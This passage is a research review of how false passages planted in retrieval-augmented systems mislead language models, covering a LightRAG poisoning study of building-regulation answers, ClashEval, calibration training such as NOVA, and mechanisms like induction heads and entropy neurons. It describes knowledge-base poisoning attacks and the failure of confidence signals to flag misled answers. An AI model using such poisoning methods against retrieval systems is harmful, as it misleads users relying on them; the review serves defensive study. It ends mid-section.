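*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) measured two kinds of stated confidence in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model. The model answered 150 questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and was asked each one three times. It worked inside LightRAG, a system that retrieves passages and consults a graph of facts extracted from the documents. The attacks planted false passages for about half of the questions at a time.

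The first measure was the wording of the answers: how many made strong assertions, and how often they hedged.

| | Original documents | With false passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 444 | 437 |
| Right | 398 | 297 |
| Wrong | 6 | 16 |
| Neither | 40 | 124 |
| Strongly asserted, all answers | 62.8% | 58.6% |
| Strongly asserted, right answers | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| Strongly asserted, wrong answers | 66.7% | 75.0% |

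Accuracy fell by 21.6 points, but the share of strongly asserted answers fell by only 4.3 points (before rounding), and hedging did not increase. Wrong answers sounded, if anything, more certain than right ones, but the 75% figure represents only 12 of 16 answers, so the difference could easily be chance.

The table also shows that most of the lost accuracy came from answers in the "neither" row, presumably the ones marked partly right. These rose by 84, while answers scored as plainly wrong rose by only ten. The accuracy figure counts the "neither" answers as failures, but the comparison of right and wrong answers leaves them out, so the tone of most of the answers that got worse is unknown.

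The answers did show one sign of awareness. About 28 of the 297 right answers given with false passages (9.4%) mentioned a conflict between sources, while none given with the original documents did. Because these warnings came with right answers, a reader who distrusted every answer that mentioned a conflict would have rejected some good ones.

The second measure was the model's rating of its own confidence from 1 to 5, taken in a later batch of runs with five false passages per targeted question. On the original documents, the model gave 95% of its answers the top rating, and 91.4% of those were right. With false passages, it gave 75% the top rating, and 61.6% of those were right. Calibration error rose from 0.104 to 0.309, and AUROC fell from 0.650 to 0.489.

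On only the 75 targeted questions, AUROC was 0.188, meaning that right answers usually had lower ratings than wrong ones. The model gave the top rating to 134 answers to these questions, of which only about 16 were right. The thesis treats this result as descriptive only, and the sample is small. A plausible explanation is that a model that detects two conflicting figures may lower its rating and also be more likely to choose the correct figure, while a model that misses the conflict repeats the false figure with full confidence. The conflict warnings in the right answers are consistent with this explanation.

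Reversing the confidence ratings would help only if an operator knew which questions had false passages. It would give an AUROC of 0.812 on the targeted questions, but on the original documents the ratings already tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

A separate model that checked whether the cited passages supported each answer had the same problem. Without a filter to remove false passages, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.21. Of the 115 wrong answers it approved, 110 cited a planted passage. Those passages did support the answers, so the checker had judged support correctly. Among approved answers that cited no planted passage, its AUROC was 0.81.

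### What models write about absurd evidence

Self-ratings might fail because the model never notices anything odd, or because it notices and its confidence does not change. The medical experiment by Mo and colleagues gives some evidence on this. They replaced the real treatments in clinical trial reports with hammers and mustard gas, then measured the models' answer probabilities. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge from the models' written reasoning whether they had recognised the treatment as implausible.

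Some responses explicitly questioned the passage they were given, including one that called cocaine a toxic substance that no one would use in HIV treatment. Others reinterpreted the oddity to make it fit. One supposed that "SIM card" might mean a flat material that was possibly absorbable or took up very little space. Many went on with the task without questioning the oddity. Given trial results for a ladder, one model planned to subtract the control group's percentage from the ladder group's.

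The models rarely recognized a problem explicitly even without the trial reports, and they largely stopped doing so once they had them. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses showed no awareness of a problem. Asking the model to act as an experienced clinician did not make it choose "uncertain" more often.

Mo and colleagues then tested two ways of alerting models to problems in the evidence, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged implausible or dangerous evidence, and the researchers included its flags in the prompt with the evidence. In the other, the model first answered from memory and then saw that answer together with the evidence. The models mentioned implausibility more often in their reasoning and became slightly more uncertain, but they still tended to accept the evidence. Mo and colleagues conclude that the remedy probably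 has to come from training.

### Training a model to doubt its passages

The argument for calibration training is that ordinary training does little to reward a model for reporting low confidence in an answer taken from a passage, and reinforcement learning can add that reward. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model this way and reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.036, compared with 0.340 for P(True). The share of wrong answers given with high confidence fell to 3.2%. Rescaling the confidence scores after the fact still left more than half of the wrong answers overconfident. These results come from five ordinary question sets, including HotpotQA and Natural Questions, so they don't show how much confidence such a model would report after reading a false passage.

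*NOVA* trains models directly on false passages. It starts from the test mentioned earlier, in which Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model received a true passage either alone or with two false ones. When the false passages were added, average stated confidence stayed about the same but accuracy fell, so ECE rose by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the reasoning model, apparently in percentage points. AUROC fell by 9.1% and 16.1%, meaning stated confidence also became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

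From this, *NOVA* derives three rules for what a model should do:

1. If the passages include a false one, answer from memory, with the confidence the model would have had without any passage.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, ignore them.
3. If no passage helps, answer from memory.

The argument for the first rule is that a model cannot reliably tell which of two conflicting passages is true. Under this rule, the model's confidence when passages conflict is only as good as its prior confidence, and the model can miss a correction when its memory is wrong and one of the passages is right.

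To turn the rules into training data, the researchers took questions from HotpotQA's training set and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write false, merely related and irrelevant passages for each. They then built sets of three passages. Some sets combined the true passage with at least one false one, some with related or irrelevant text, and some had no passage that answered the question.

The model being trained then wrote several responses to each set. In each response it judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the set as a whole pointed to one answer, and gave its own answer and a confidence. The researchers kept only responses that had the right format, judged the passages correctly and reasoned with the appropriate rule. From these they chose the response with the lowest Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a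 wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. After balancing the three kinds of set, they fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples.

Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained, then tested on four question sets. The table averages the results over all the models and question sets.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a confidence | 0.41 | 0.66 |
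| P(True) | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Putting the rules in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| *NOVA* | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The full method reduced ECE by 10.9 points compared with just asking the model for its confidence. Training on the same answers and confidence values, without the written judgements, brought no improvement on average. This suggests that the benefit comes from learning to assess the passages rather than from copying suitable confidence values. Putting the rules in the prompt achieved about half of the full method's improvement in ECE but none of its improvement in AUROC.

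The gains also held in two other tests. *NOVA* calls the first out-of-distribution, but it only modestly changed the setup, giving the models five passages per question instead of three on two of the same question sets. ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.20. The second test used passages from a real search method, Contriever, instead of passages written for the experiment. This is closer to how people would use the models. ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30, and AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.71.

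Despite these improvements, the trained models are still poorly calibrated. *NOVA* cites a rule of thumb that an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory, and in the main test all four models remained above that threshold after training. Their accuracy held steady or improved in three of four cases. The researchers did not train any larger or proprietary models.

A more important limit is that every training set with a false passage also contained the true one, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when passages disagree. It was never trained on a false passage that nothing else in the prompt contradicted. Such a passage would look like consistent evidence, and the training gives no reason to expect low confidence in the answer. The reported averages also don't separate misled answers from other errors. One analysis found that ECE fell on the questions with conflicting passages, but a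 general drop in confidence could have caused this.

### Calibration depends on the mix of passages

A general drop in confidence can improve calibration without helping anyone tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a model always follows its passage, so it is right when the passage is true and wrong when it is false, and it always states 95% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated if 95% of passages are true, but overconfident by 45 points if only half are. Retraining it to state 50% confidence every time would fix the second case, but would make it underconfident by 45 points when 95% of passages are true.

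| Share of passages that are true | ECE when it always says 95% | ECE when it always says 50% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |

A model that always states the same confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 on every mix of true and false passages. Its ECE can still be zero on any one mix, if that confidence equals its accuracy there, even though it has learned nothing about which passages are false. A low ECE on ordinary questions, such as GPT-5's on *ConfidenceBench*, is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated when someone has planted the top result in a search engine.

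For confidence to give a warning, it has to vary with something that differs between true and false passages. Suppose the model still follows every passage but states a lower confidence when it notices a problem. If it notices one in a share d of false passages and wrongly suspects a share f of true ones, then

AUROC = ½ + (d − f)/2

If a model notices a problem in 40% of false passages and in no true ones (d = 0.4, f = 0), its AUROC is 0.70, whatever share of the passages is true. The confidence it should state still depends on that share. When the model notices no problem, its answer is right 97% of the time if 95% of passages are true, but only 62.5% if half are. An operator who knew the share could correct the stated confidence by rescaling it. Training can raise AUROC only by raising d or lowering f, which means making the model better at judging passages.

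All this assumes that d and f stay the same when the passages come from a new source. *BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) tested a related assumption with a system that decides whether to search again, check its passages, answer or abstain. A language model rates the evidence on points such as how well it supports an answer and whether it conflicts. A small formula, the calibrator, combines these ratings with a few other measures to estimate the probability that the system will answer correctly. This estimate is separate from the confidence the answering model would state, but it also has to hold for passages from new sources.

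Pu fitted the calibrator on 300 HotpotQA questions and then left it unchanged. Across six question sets, it shrank the gap between the highest and lowest median scores from 0.352 to 0.048, so a single threshold could serve all six. But when the evidence changed from Wikipedia text to web snippets, average AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.651. Rescaling cannot repair that loss, because the ratings themselves had become less informative about whether the answer would be right.

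Pu's system often detected conflicting evidence but had much more difficulty identifying which side was right. Its conflict rating crossed the threshold in 72% of cases with misleading passages and 8% of ordinary cases. Under the formula above, this gives an AUROC of 0.82 for telling the two kinds of case apart, although the questions also came from different datasets. When passages were misleading, the system gave the true answer to only 30% of questions and the false answer to 25%, compared with false-answer rates of 35% to 41% for simpler systems.

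## Why repeating a passage makes a model more certain

Zhou and colleagues found that models became less uncertain when a false passage turned their right answers into wrong ones. One proposed reason is that language models have internal components that copy earlier text, and copying can make a model more certain whether or not the text is true. Training encourages copying because it helps a model predict ordinary writing, much of which repeats itself.

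Researchers test such explanations in two ways. They can check whether a component is more active when the model gives a certain kind of answer, which shows only a correlation. Or they can intervene, often by replacing the component's output with zero or its average (known as ablation), and see what changes. This can show that the component contributes to the effect.

### Induction heads

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, move information between tokens through attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and passes on information mainly from those with the highest weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, study a type they call the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the simplest version works like this:

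1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" now carries the information that it followed "cat".
2. When "cat" appears again, the induction head matches it against these records and puts most of its weight on "sat".
3. The head raises the logit of "sat", which makes it a more likely next token.

The same steps then promote "on", "the" and "mat". The rule does not depend on what the words mean, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. Ablation experiments showed that these heads account for much of small models' ability to use earlier text. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

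Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later ablated attention heads in larger models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In one task, Llama-3-8B saw ten labelled examples and had to say whether four letters repeated a pair, as in "Q A Q A". Ablating the 1% of heads that scored highest for induction cut its accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while ablating the same number of random heads cut it only to 85.9%. Blocking only the induction heads' attention to tokens that had followed ones similar to the current token cut accuracy to 65.3%, so most of the loss came from disrupting this attention pattern.

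The match does not have to be exact. In another task, the model labelled pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal, and the examples never included the pair it had to label. Ablating 3% of the heads cut accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while ablating random heads left it at 98.3%. This matters for search results, because a question seldom repeats a passage's exact wording.

### A worked example

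Suppose an invented passage reads "The architect of the Orme Bridge was Keller", and the model has begun its answer with "The architect of the Orme Bridge was". An induction head can match these words to the same words in the passage and raise the logit of "Keller".

Suppose also that the right answer is Lindqvist. Without the passage, the model gives Lindqvist a logit of 3, Keller 1, Osei 1 and Brandt 0. The table shows what happens when copying adds the same amount to the logit of whichever name the passage contains.

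| Added to the logit | Passage names Lindqvist (true) | Passage names Keller (false) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lindqvist 0.76, entropy 0.80 | Lindqvist 0.76, entropy 0.80 |
| 2 | Lindqvist 0.96, entropy 0.22 | Lindqvist and Keller 0.46 each, entropy 0.97 |
| 6 | Lindqvist 0.999, entropy 0.01 | Keller 0.98, entropy 0.11 |

A large addition to either name's score makes the model nearly certain of that name. A small addition to the false name's score makes the model less certain, because it brings the two names close to a tie. Copying from the passage therefore does not always lower uncertainty, which should be lowest when the passage's name scores well above the other.

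The misled answer in the last row is slightly less certain than the right one, so the conflict has a small effect on certainty. But this difference can't show which name is correct, because the right-hand column would contain the same numbers if Keller were the architect and the model's memory were wrong.

### Contextual entrainment

Models also raise the probability of words that appear in the prompt, even when there is no repeated sequence to continue. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. When they put the random word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, "Promotion" became a more probable answer. Such words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which could rise 10- to 100-fold. Many would still be unlikely answers, so entrainment alone does not make a model confident.

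Disabling particular heads weakens the effect. Niu and colleagues identified the 36 heads, out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, that mattered most for questions about capital cities. When the prompt contained a distracting statement, the distracting word ranked about 38th on average among possible next tokens. Setting the 36 heads' output to zero moved it to about 1,290th, much closer to its rank of 1,757th without the statement. Other kinds of question involved different sets of heads.

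Their false statements were about a different subject from the question, such as a statement about Germany's capital before a question about Nigeria's. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, also tested statements that answered the question incorrectly, such as "Tokyo is part of France" before "Which country is Tokyo in?" They used 26 models in all and measured the change in each sentence's average log-probability per token. Putting a sentence in the prompt made it more probable as a response, even when it was false.

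The false statements also changed the models' answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training to follow instructions, fell from 79.4% accuracy to 22.4%. The instruction-tuned version fell from 79.2% to 55.3%. Some of this was general distraction, because a true statement about a different subject also lowered accuracy, to 44.7% for the base model and 73.0% for the instruction-tuned model. Most of the instruction-tuned model's fall to 55.3% therefore seems to come from the false claim.

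False statements could also raise the probability of right answers. Liu and Chu compare this with earlier findings that worked examples help a model even when their labels are wrong. A false statement still indicates the topic and form of the expected answer. After "Tokyo is part of France", any response beginning "Tokyo is part of" may become more probable, including one that ends in "Japan". Niu and colleagues give a similar example with a true statement. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russia's language they included "Spanish". When the right answer becomes more probable, the passage may still have misled the model, because the false answer's probability can rise even more.

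Studies disagree about whether larger models copy false statements less. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested Cerebras-GPT, a family of models from 2023. A false statement added 9.69 to the wrong answer's logit in the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, but only 2.30 in the largest, with 13 billion. The boost to random words grew from 0.82 to 1.97. Liu and Chu tested newer models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that the boost to a false sentence grew slightly with size. The difference may be because the first study measured a single token's logit and the second measured the average log-probability of a sentence.

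Liu and Chu also switched off a shared set of 2% to 4% of the attention heads, which cut the average boost to sentences in the prompt from 2.02 to 1.11. Switching off random heads left it at 2.01. They found these heads by training masks on true statements about other subjects, so the result does not show that the same heads produce misled answers.

### Entropy neurons

Other components limit the certainty that copying creates. A neuron in a language model is a unit that computes one number and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the model's activations. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a small group in the final layer known as entropy neurons, which change how spread out the next-token probabilities are but have little effect on which token leads. They work indirectly:

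1. An entropy neuron adds a vector in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits.
2. Before computing the logits, the model rescales its activations to a standard size. The added vector makes the total larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else.
3. The differences between the logits shrink by about the same factor, which evens out the probabilities but keeps their order.

In the bridge example, the large addition to Keller's logit made the four logits 7, 3, 1 and 0. Halving them would lower Keller's probability from 0.98 to 0.82 and raise the entropy from 0.11 to 0.63, but Keller would still be the most likely answer.

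Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons while holding the rescaling fixed. The rescaling accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a similar ablation in GPT-2 Medium. Removing three such neurons lowered entropy by over 3% but changed prediction error by only 0.1%.

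Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy. Entropy dropped sharply in the copy, as expected when the model can repeat what it has seen. They then capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average over the first 100 tokens, and entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's certainty.

In a second intervention, Stolfo and colleagues forced three induction heads to attend only to the first token, which lowered the neuron's activation almost to its level before the repetition began. Induction heads, which copy earlier text, therefore help activate a neuron that counteracts the certainty they create. On ordinary text, the neuron made right predictions slightly worse and limited the penalty for confident wrong ones. It acts as a general hedge, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes a false passage from a true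 one. The experiments concerned next-token prediction, and the researchers leave question answering to future work.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested entropy neurons using prompts that begin with a false statement, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They fixed the neurons at their average activation in five models and checked whether each answer matched the false statement, the model's memory or neither. They conclude that entropy neurons restrain copying from the prompt.

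The source of the answer changed in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases. In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, it changed more often than with at least 98 of 100 random sets of neurons, but the evidence was weaker for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. The table shows how often answers switched to the false statement, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | Answers that had matched neither | Answers that had come from memory |
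|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Only the right-hand column covers cases where a model abandoned what it had learned for a false statement. Mistral-7B did this clearly more often without its entropy neurons, and Phi-1.5 slightly more often. In the other three models, ablating entropy neurons caused fewer such switches than ablating random ones. The study is therefore weak evidence that entropy neurons keep a model from abandoning what it learned. A small effect is also expected, since shrinking all the logits together does not change which answer has the highest logit.

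Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only the final layer, that the effect varied between models, and that they did not explain why these neurons limit copying. The result also depends heavily on the replacement value. Fixing Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons at an extremely high activation instead of their average changed the source of 99.5% of answers, perhaps because such an unusual value disrupts the model.

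### Adjusting entropy for copying

*INTRYGUE* uses both mechanisms to explain why entropy poorly separates supported from unsupported answers in RAG. When a model copies an answer from a passage, induction heads lower the entropy but also activate entropy neurons, which raise it again. A well-supported answer can then look as uncertain as an unsupported one. The evidence for each step is different.

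| Step | Test | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads are more active in supported answers | Their activity separated supported from unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 | Correlation |
| Induction heads lower entropy in right answers | Ablating the top five raised entropy more than ablating random heads | Intervention |
| Induction heads activate entropy neurons | The neurons' activation usually fell when the heads were ablated | Intervention |
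| Entropy neurons raise entropy | Ablating 30 of them lowered entropy, while ablating random neurons barely changed it | Intervention |
| The two opposing effects make entropy a poor detector | None, only an argument from the other steps | Inference |

The method corrects for this by lowering the entropy score when the induction heads are active. An induction head with nothing to copy tends to put its attention on an uninformative token, such as the first token or a line break. For each position in the text, *SinkRate* averages the weight that the answer's tokens give it, and then takes the largest average. A high SinkRate means that the head is probably idle. The score is

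score = f(s₁ … sₖ) × g(e₁ … eₙ)

where s₁ to sₖ are the SinkRates of the k strongest induction heads and e₁ to eₙ are the entropies at the answer's n tokens. For long answers, the better version multiplies the lowest SinkRate by the highest entropy. For short answers, it multiplies the two averages. An answer with an entropy of 1.2 and a SinkRate of 0.2 scores 0.24, while one with an entropy of 0.8 and a SinkRate of 0.7 scores 0.56. The first has more entropy, but the second looks riskier because the model was probably not copying.

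Compared with using the highest token entropy alone, this raised AUROC on long answers to search questions from 0.67 to 0.77 for Mistral-7B, from 0.65 to 0.72 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.62 to 0.73 for Llama 2 13B. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions with short answers, the result was within 0.01 of plain average entropy for five of six models. Copying is a poor guide there because a correct "yes" or "no" may not appear in the passage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method wrongly flagged 43% of good yes/no answers, against 31% for average entropy.

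The gains on long answers do not confirm the explanation behind the method. SinkRate was already a fair detector by itself, so combining it with entropy could help even if entropy neurons were not involved in the problem.

Like the perplexity test by Ansari and Agrahari, *INTRYGUE* is meant to detect answers that the passage does not support. Its stated limitations include reporting low uncertainty when a model faithfully repeats false text. Such an answer would tend to have both low entropy and a low SinkRate, so multiplying them lowers the estimated uncertainty further, when the correction should raise it.

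The main gap in the evidence is whether copying makes a model more confident in its answer when a false passage has misled it. A direct test would ablate induction heads on questions where the model had been misled, then check whether its confidence in the false answer fell. None of the closest ablations here did this. *INTRYGUE* measured entropy on right answers, Tighidet and colleagues counted how often answers matched each source, and Stolfo and colleagues used repeated text with no question to answer.

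## Whether confidence before reading predicts who will be swayed

If copying from a passage adds a fixed amount to the logit of the passage's answer, a model should be harder to mislead when its own answer starts with a larger lead. In the bridge example, adding 2 to Keller's logit produced a tie because Lindqvist led by only 2. With a lead of 5, the right answer would still have had a probability of 0.94 after the same addition. The model's confidence before reading might therefore predict which answers a false passage will change.

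### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, propose a measure of how far a passage moves a model. The persuasion score of a passage c for a question q compares the probability of each answer a before and after the passage:

persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, and a false passage changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The score is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.15 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A passage that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores 0.

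The score measures movement in any direction, so a true passage that raised the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.99 would score 0.18. The score is also higher when a passage overturns a confident answer than when it overturns a doubtful one. If the model had started with 0.99 on the right answer and 0.01 on the wrong one, the same false passage would have scored 3.82.

Susceptibility belongs to the question. It is the average persuasion score over all passages, weighted by how likely each passage is.

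Du and colleagues expected short statements placed before a question to sway models less when the question was about something familiar. For 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, they compared questions about 50 real entities with questions about 50 names invented by GPT-4. They used Pythia, a family of models from 2023. The version with 6.9 billion parameters was significantly less susceptible on real entities than on invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question and 61 of the 122 kinds of yes-or-no question. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the rank correlation was only −0.23.

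This is modest support, and some of it may come from how the score works. Each entity appeared in only 6 of the 600 statements, so its susceptibility mostly reflects how much statements about other things disturb the answer. The formal definition also treats p(a | q) as an average over all passages, so susceptibility cannot exceed the entropy of that average distribution. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the limit is 0.50 nats. If the average distribution is concentrated on one answer, susceptibility must therefore be low, however the model responds to a well-written false passage.

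A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024), found that models were about equally susceptible on questions about real and invented entities. Larger models were also no less susceptible than small ones. The paper estimates susceptibility from how sharply the answer distribution reacts to small changes in the model's input, which is up to 70 times faster than the earlier method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be why they found no difference between real and invented entities. It assumes that a passage changes the input only slightly, which fits poorly when the passage reverses an answer.

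### Confidence and adoption in ClashEval

ClashEval, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, directly tests whether a model's confidence before reading predicts if it will be swayed. Its questions cover drug doses, sports records, news, years, names and places, and the researchers altered the answers in the documents by graded amounts.

| Kind of answer | Changes to the true answer |
|---|---|
| Doses, records, news figures | Ten multiples, from 0.1 to 10 times the true value |
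| Years | Ten shifts of up to 100 years, earlier or later |
| Names, such as Bob Green | Rob Greene (slight), Bilgorn Grevalle (significant), Blob Lawnface (comical) |
| Places, such as Miami | Fort Lauderdale (slight), Marisole (significant), Miameme (comical) |

The next table shows what six models did when their answer from memory was right and the document was wrong.

| Model | Kept the right answer | Took the false one | Gave neither |
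|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

For the three models whose token probabilities are available (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3), Wu and colleagues sorted the answers given without a document into ten bins by average token probability and measured how often the model adopted the document's value in each bin. Adoption fell as prior probability rose in all six subject areas, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. A rise in prior probability from 0.5 to 0.9 corresponds to a drop in adoption of 4 percentage points at the shallowest slope and 18 at the steepest.

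Prior confidence matters more when the prompt allows the model to use its prior knowledge. A strict prompt instructed the model to rely only on the document, while a loose one instructed it to use reasonable judgement based on its prior knowledge. Under the loose prompt, the model adopted the document's answer less often, and adoption fell more steeply as prior probability rose.

Models also adopted a false value less often the further it was from their own answer, and Claude Opus resisted more than GPT-4o at the same distance. An absurd value could even lead a model to the correct answer. GPT-4o wrongly named Tatiana Poutchek as the tennis player Whitney Jones's doubles partner at a 2007 tournament, but correctly answered Sandy Gumulya when the document named "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

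In a separate comparison, adding four related documents to the altered one cut the rate at which GPT-4o adopted false values from 58.2% to 38.3%, although its prior confidence on each question was the same. Prior confidence can at best predict part of the outcome, because the outcome also depends on text the model has not yet read.

### From a slope to a single question

A clear trend across hundreds of questions can still be a poor guide to any one of them. Suppose prior probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, models adopt a share m of the false values, and adoption falls in a straight line with slope −s. The AUROC of prior confidence for predicting adoption is then

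AUROC = ½ + s / (12m(1 − m))

With m = 0.6, the slopes in ClashEval give an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.66, where 0.5 is random guessing. A narrower spread of prior probabilities would lower these figures.

Misled answers are probably even harder to predict, because they occur only on questions the model gets right from memory, where its prior confidence already tends to be high. ClashEval's slopes also include questions the model got wrong from memory, so some of the trend may reflect the difference between knowing an answer and guessing it.

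A model's confidence before it reads a document does not reliably show whether it knew the answer. The table compares how probable each model's answers were on average, when it had no document, with how often they were right.

| | GPT-4o probability | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama-3 probability | Llama-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.47 | 9% | 0.61 | 7% |
| Sports records | 0.50 | 63% | 0.76 | 38% |
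| Years | 0.77 | 54% | 0.72 | 16% |
| Drug doses | 0.82 | 58% | 0.79 | 32% |
| Names | 0.85 | 45% | 0.77 | 17% |
| Places | 0.88 | 58% | 0.85 | 29% |

The news questions came from articles published in March 2024, so the models mostly had to guess, yet Llama-3 gave its guesses an average probability of 0.61. GPT-4o was about equally confident on news and sports records, although it was right seven times as often on the records. A single confidence threshold for both subjects would therefore not separate accurate recall from guesses.

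Some of the reference answers are doubtful. One example in the paper lists the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h. Errors like this make it harder to tell whether a document misled a model or corrected it, but they do not affect the measure of how often a model copied the document.

### Correcting answers by rank

Wu and colleagues also used token probabilities to choose between the model's answer from memory and its answer when given the document. Their simple rule takes the answer with the higher average token probability. This favours the answer given with the document, because such answers tend to have high probabilities.

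The better rule compares percentiles. Suppose the model's answer from memory has a probability of 0.85, higher than 70% of its answers from memory, and its answer with the document has a probability of 0.95, higher than only 40% of its answers with documents. The percentile rule would choose the answer from memory, while the simple rule would choose the answer with the document because its probability is higher.

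The simple rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.615 to 0.693. The percentile rule did better in all three models, as the paper's table of corrections shows:

| Model | Accuracy | "Context bias" (taking a false value) | "Prior bias" (keeping a wrong memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.615 → 0.754 | 0.304 → 0.107 | 0.021 → 0.085 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.539 → 0.701 | 0.313 → 0.110 | 0.028 → 0.147 |
| Llama-3 | 0.500 → 0.649 | 0.264 → 0.111 | 0.021 → 0.188 |

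The bias figures do not match the paper's definition of context bias, which is the chance of a wrong answer when the document is wrong and the model's memory is right. For GPT-4o, that should be at least 0.608, the adoption rate in the paper's table of which source each answer matched. The figure in the table of corrections is exactly half of that, 0.304, and the other models' figures are also about half. The researchers probably divided by all the questions on which only one source was right, giving the two kinds equal weight. GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.615 fits this explanation, because it is the average of its accuracy when only memory was right (0.327) and when only the document was right (0.903).

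Doubling the bias figures makes them comparable with the adoption rates. The percentile rule cut GPT-4o's adoption of false values from 61% to about 21%. But it also made GPT-4o more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory when the document was correct, raising that rate from 4% to 17%. For Llama-3, the same rate rose from 4% to about 38%.

The rule reduces errors overall only if the document is wrong in more than a quarter of such conflicts, because by these figures GPT-4o gains 39 points when the document is wrong and loses 13 when it is right. In ClashEval's weighting, half of the documents were wrong, which is probably a far higher share than in ordinary search.

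The probabilities carry information. The percentile rule reached 75.4% accuracy, while replacing answers at random with those from memory, until prior bias reached the same 8.5%, gave only 57.5%. But the rule also needs the answer the model gives with the document, so its success doesn't show that prior confidence works by itself.

### Later tests

Newer models show the same pattern on ClashEval, at least when the false value is far from the truth. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (*When to Trust Context*, 2025) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3-70B. They sampled 32 answers per question without a document to measure how well each model knew each fact. On facts a model got right at least 85% of the time, its adoption of the false value dropped quickly as that value moved further from the truth. On facts it got right less than 30% of the time, adoption stayed above 70% even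 for extreme changes.

In this study, when the probability of a model's answer was at least 0.9, the chance that the fact belonged to the best-known group was above 88% in all five models. A high confidence threshold could therefore identify many facts that a model knows well, but a small change to a well-known fact could still mislead it.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* covers more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It uses Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each fact is, instead of measuring the model's confidence. Each model saw a false sentence either with just the question or after giving its own answer in the same conversation. The table shows how often models adopted the false answer for the least and most popular thirds of 450 facts.

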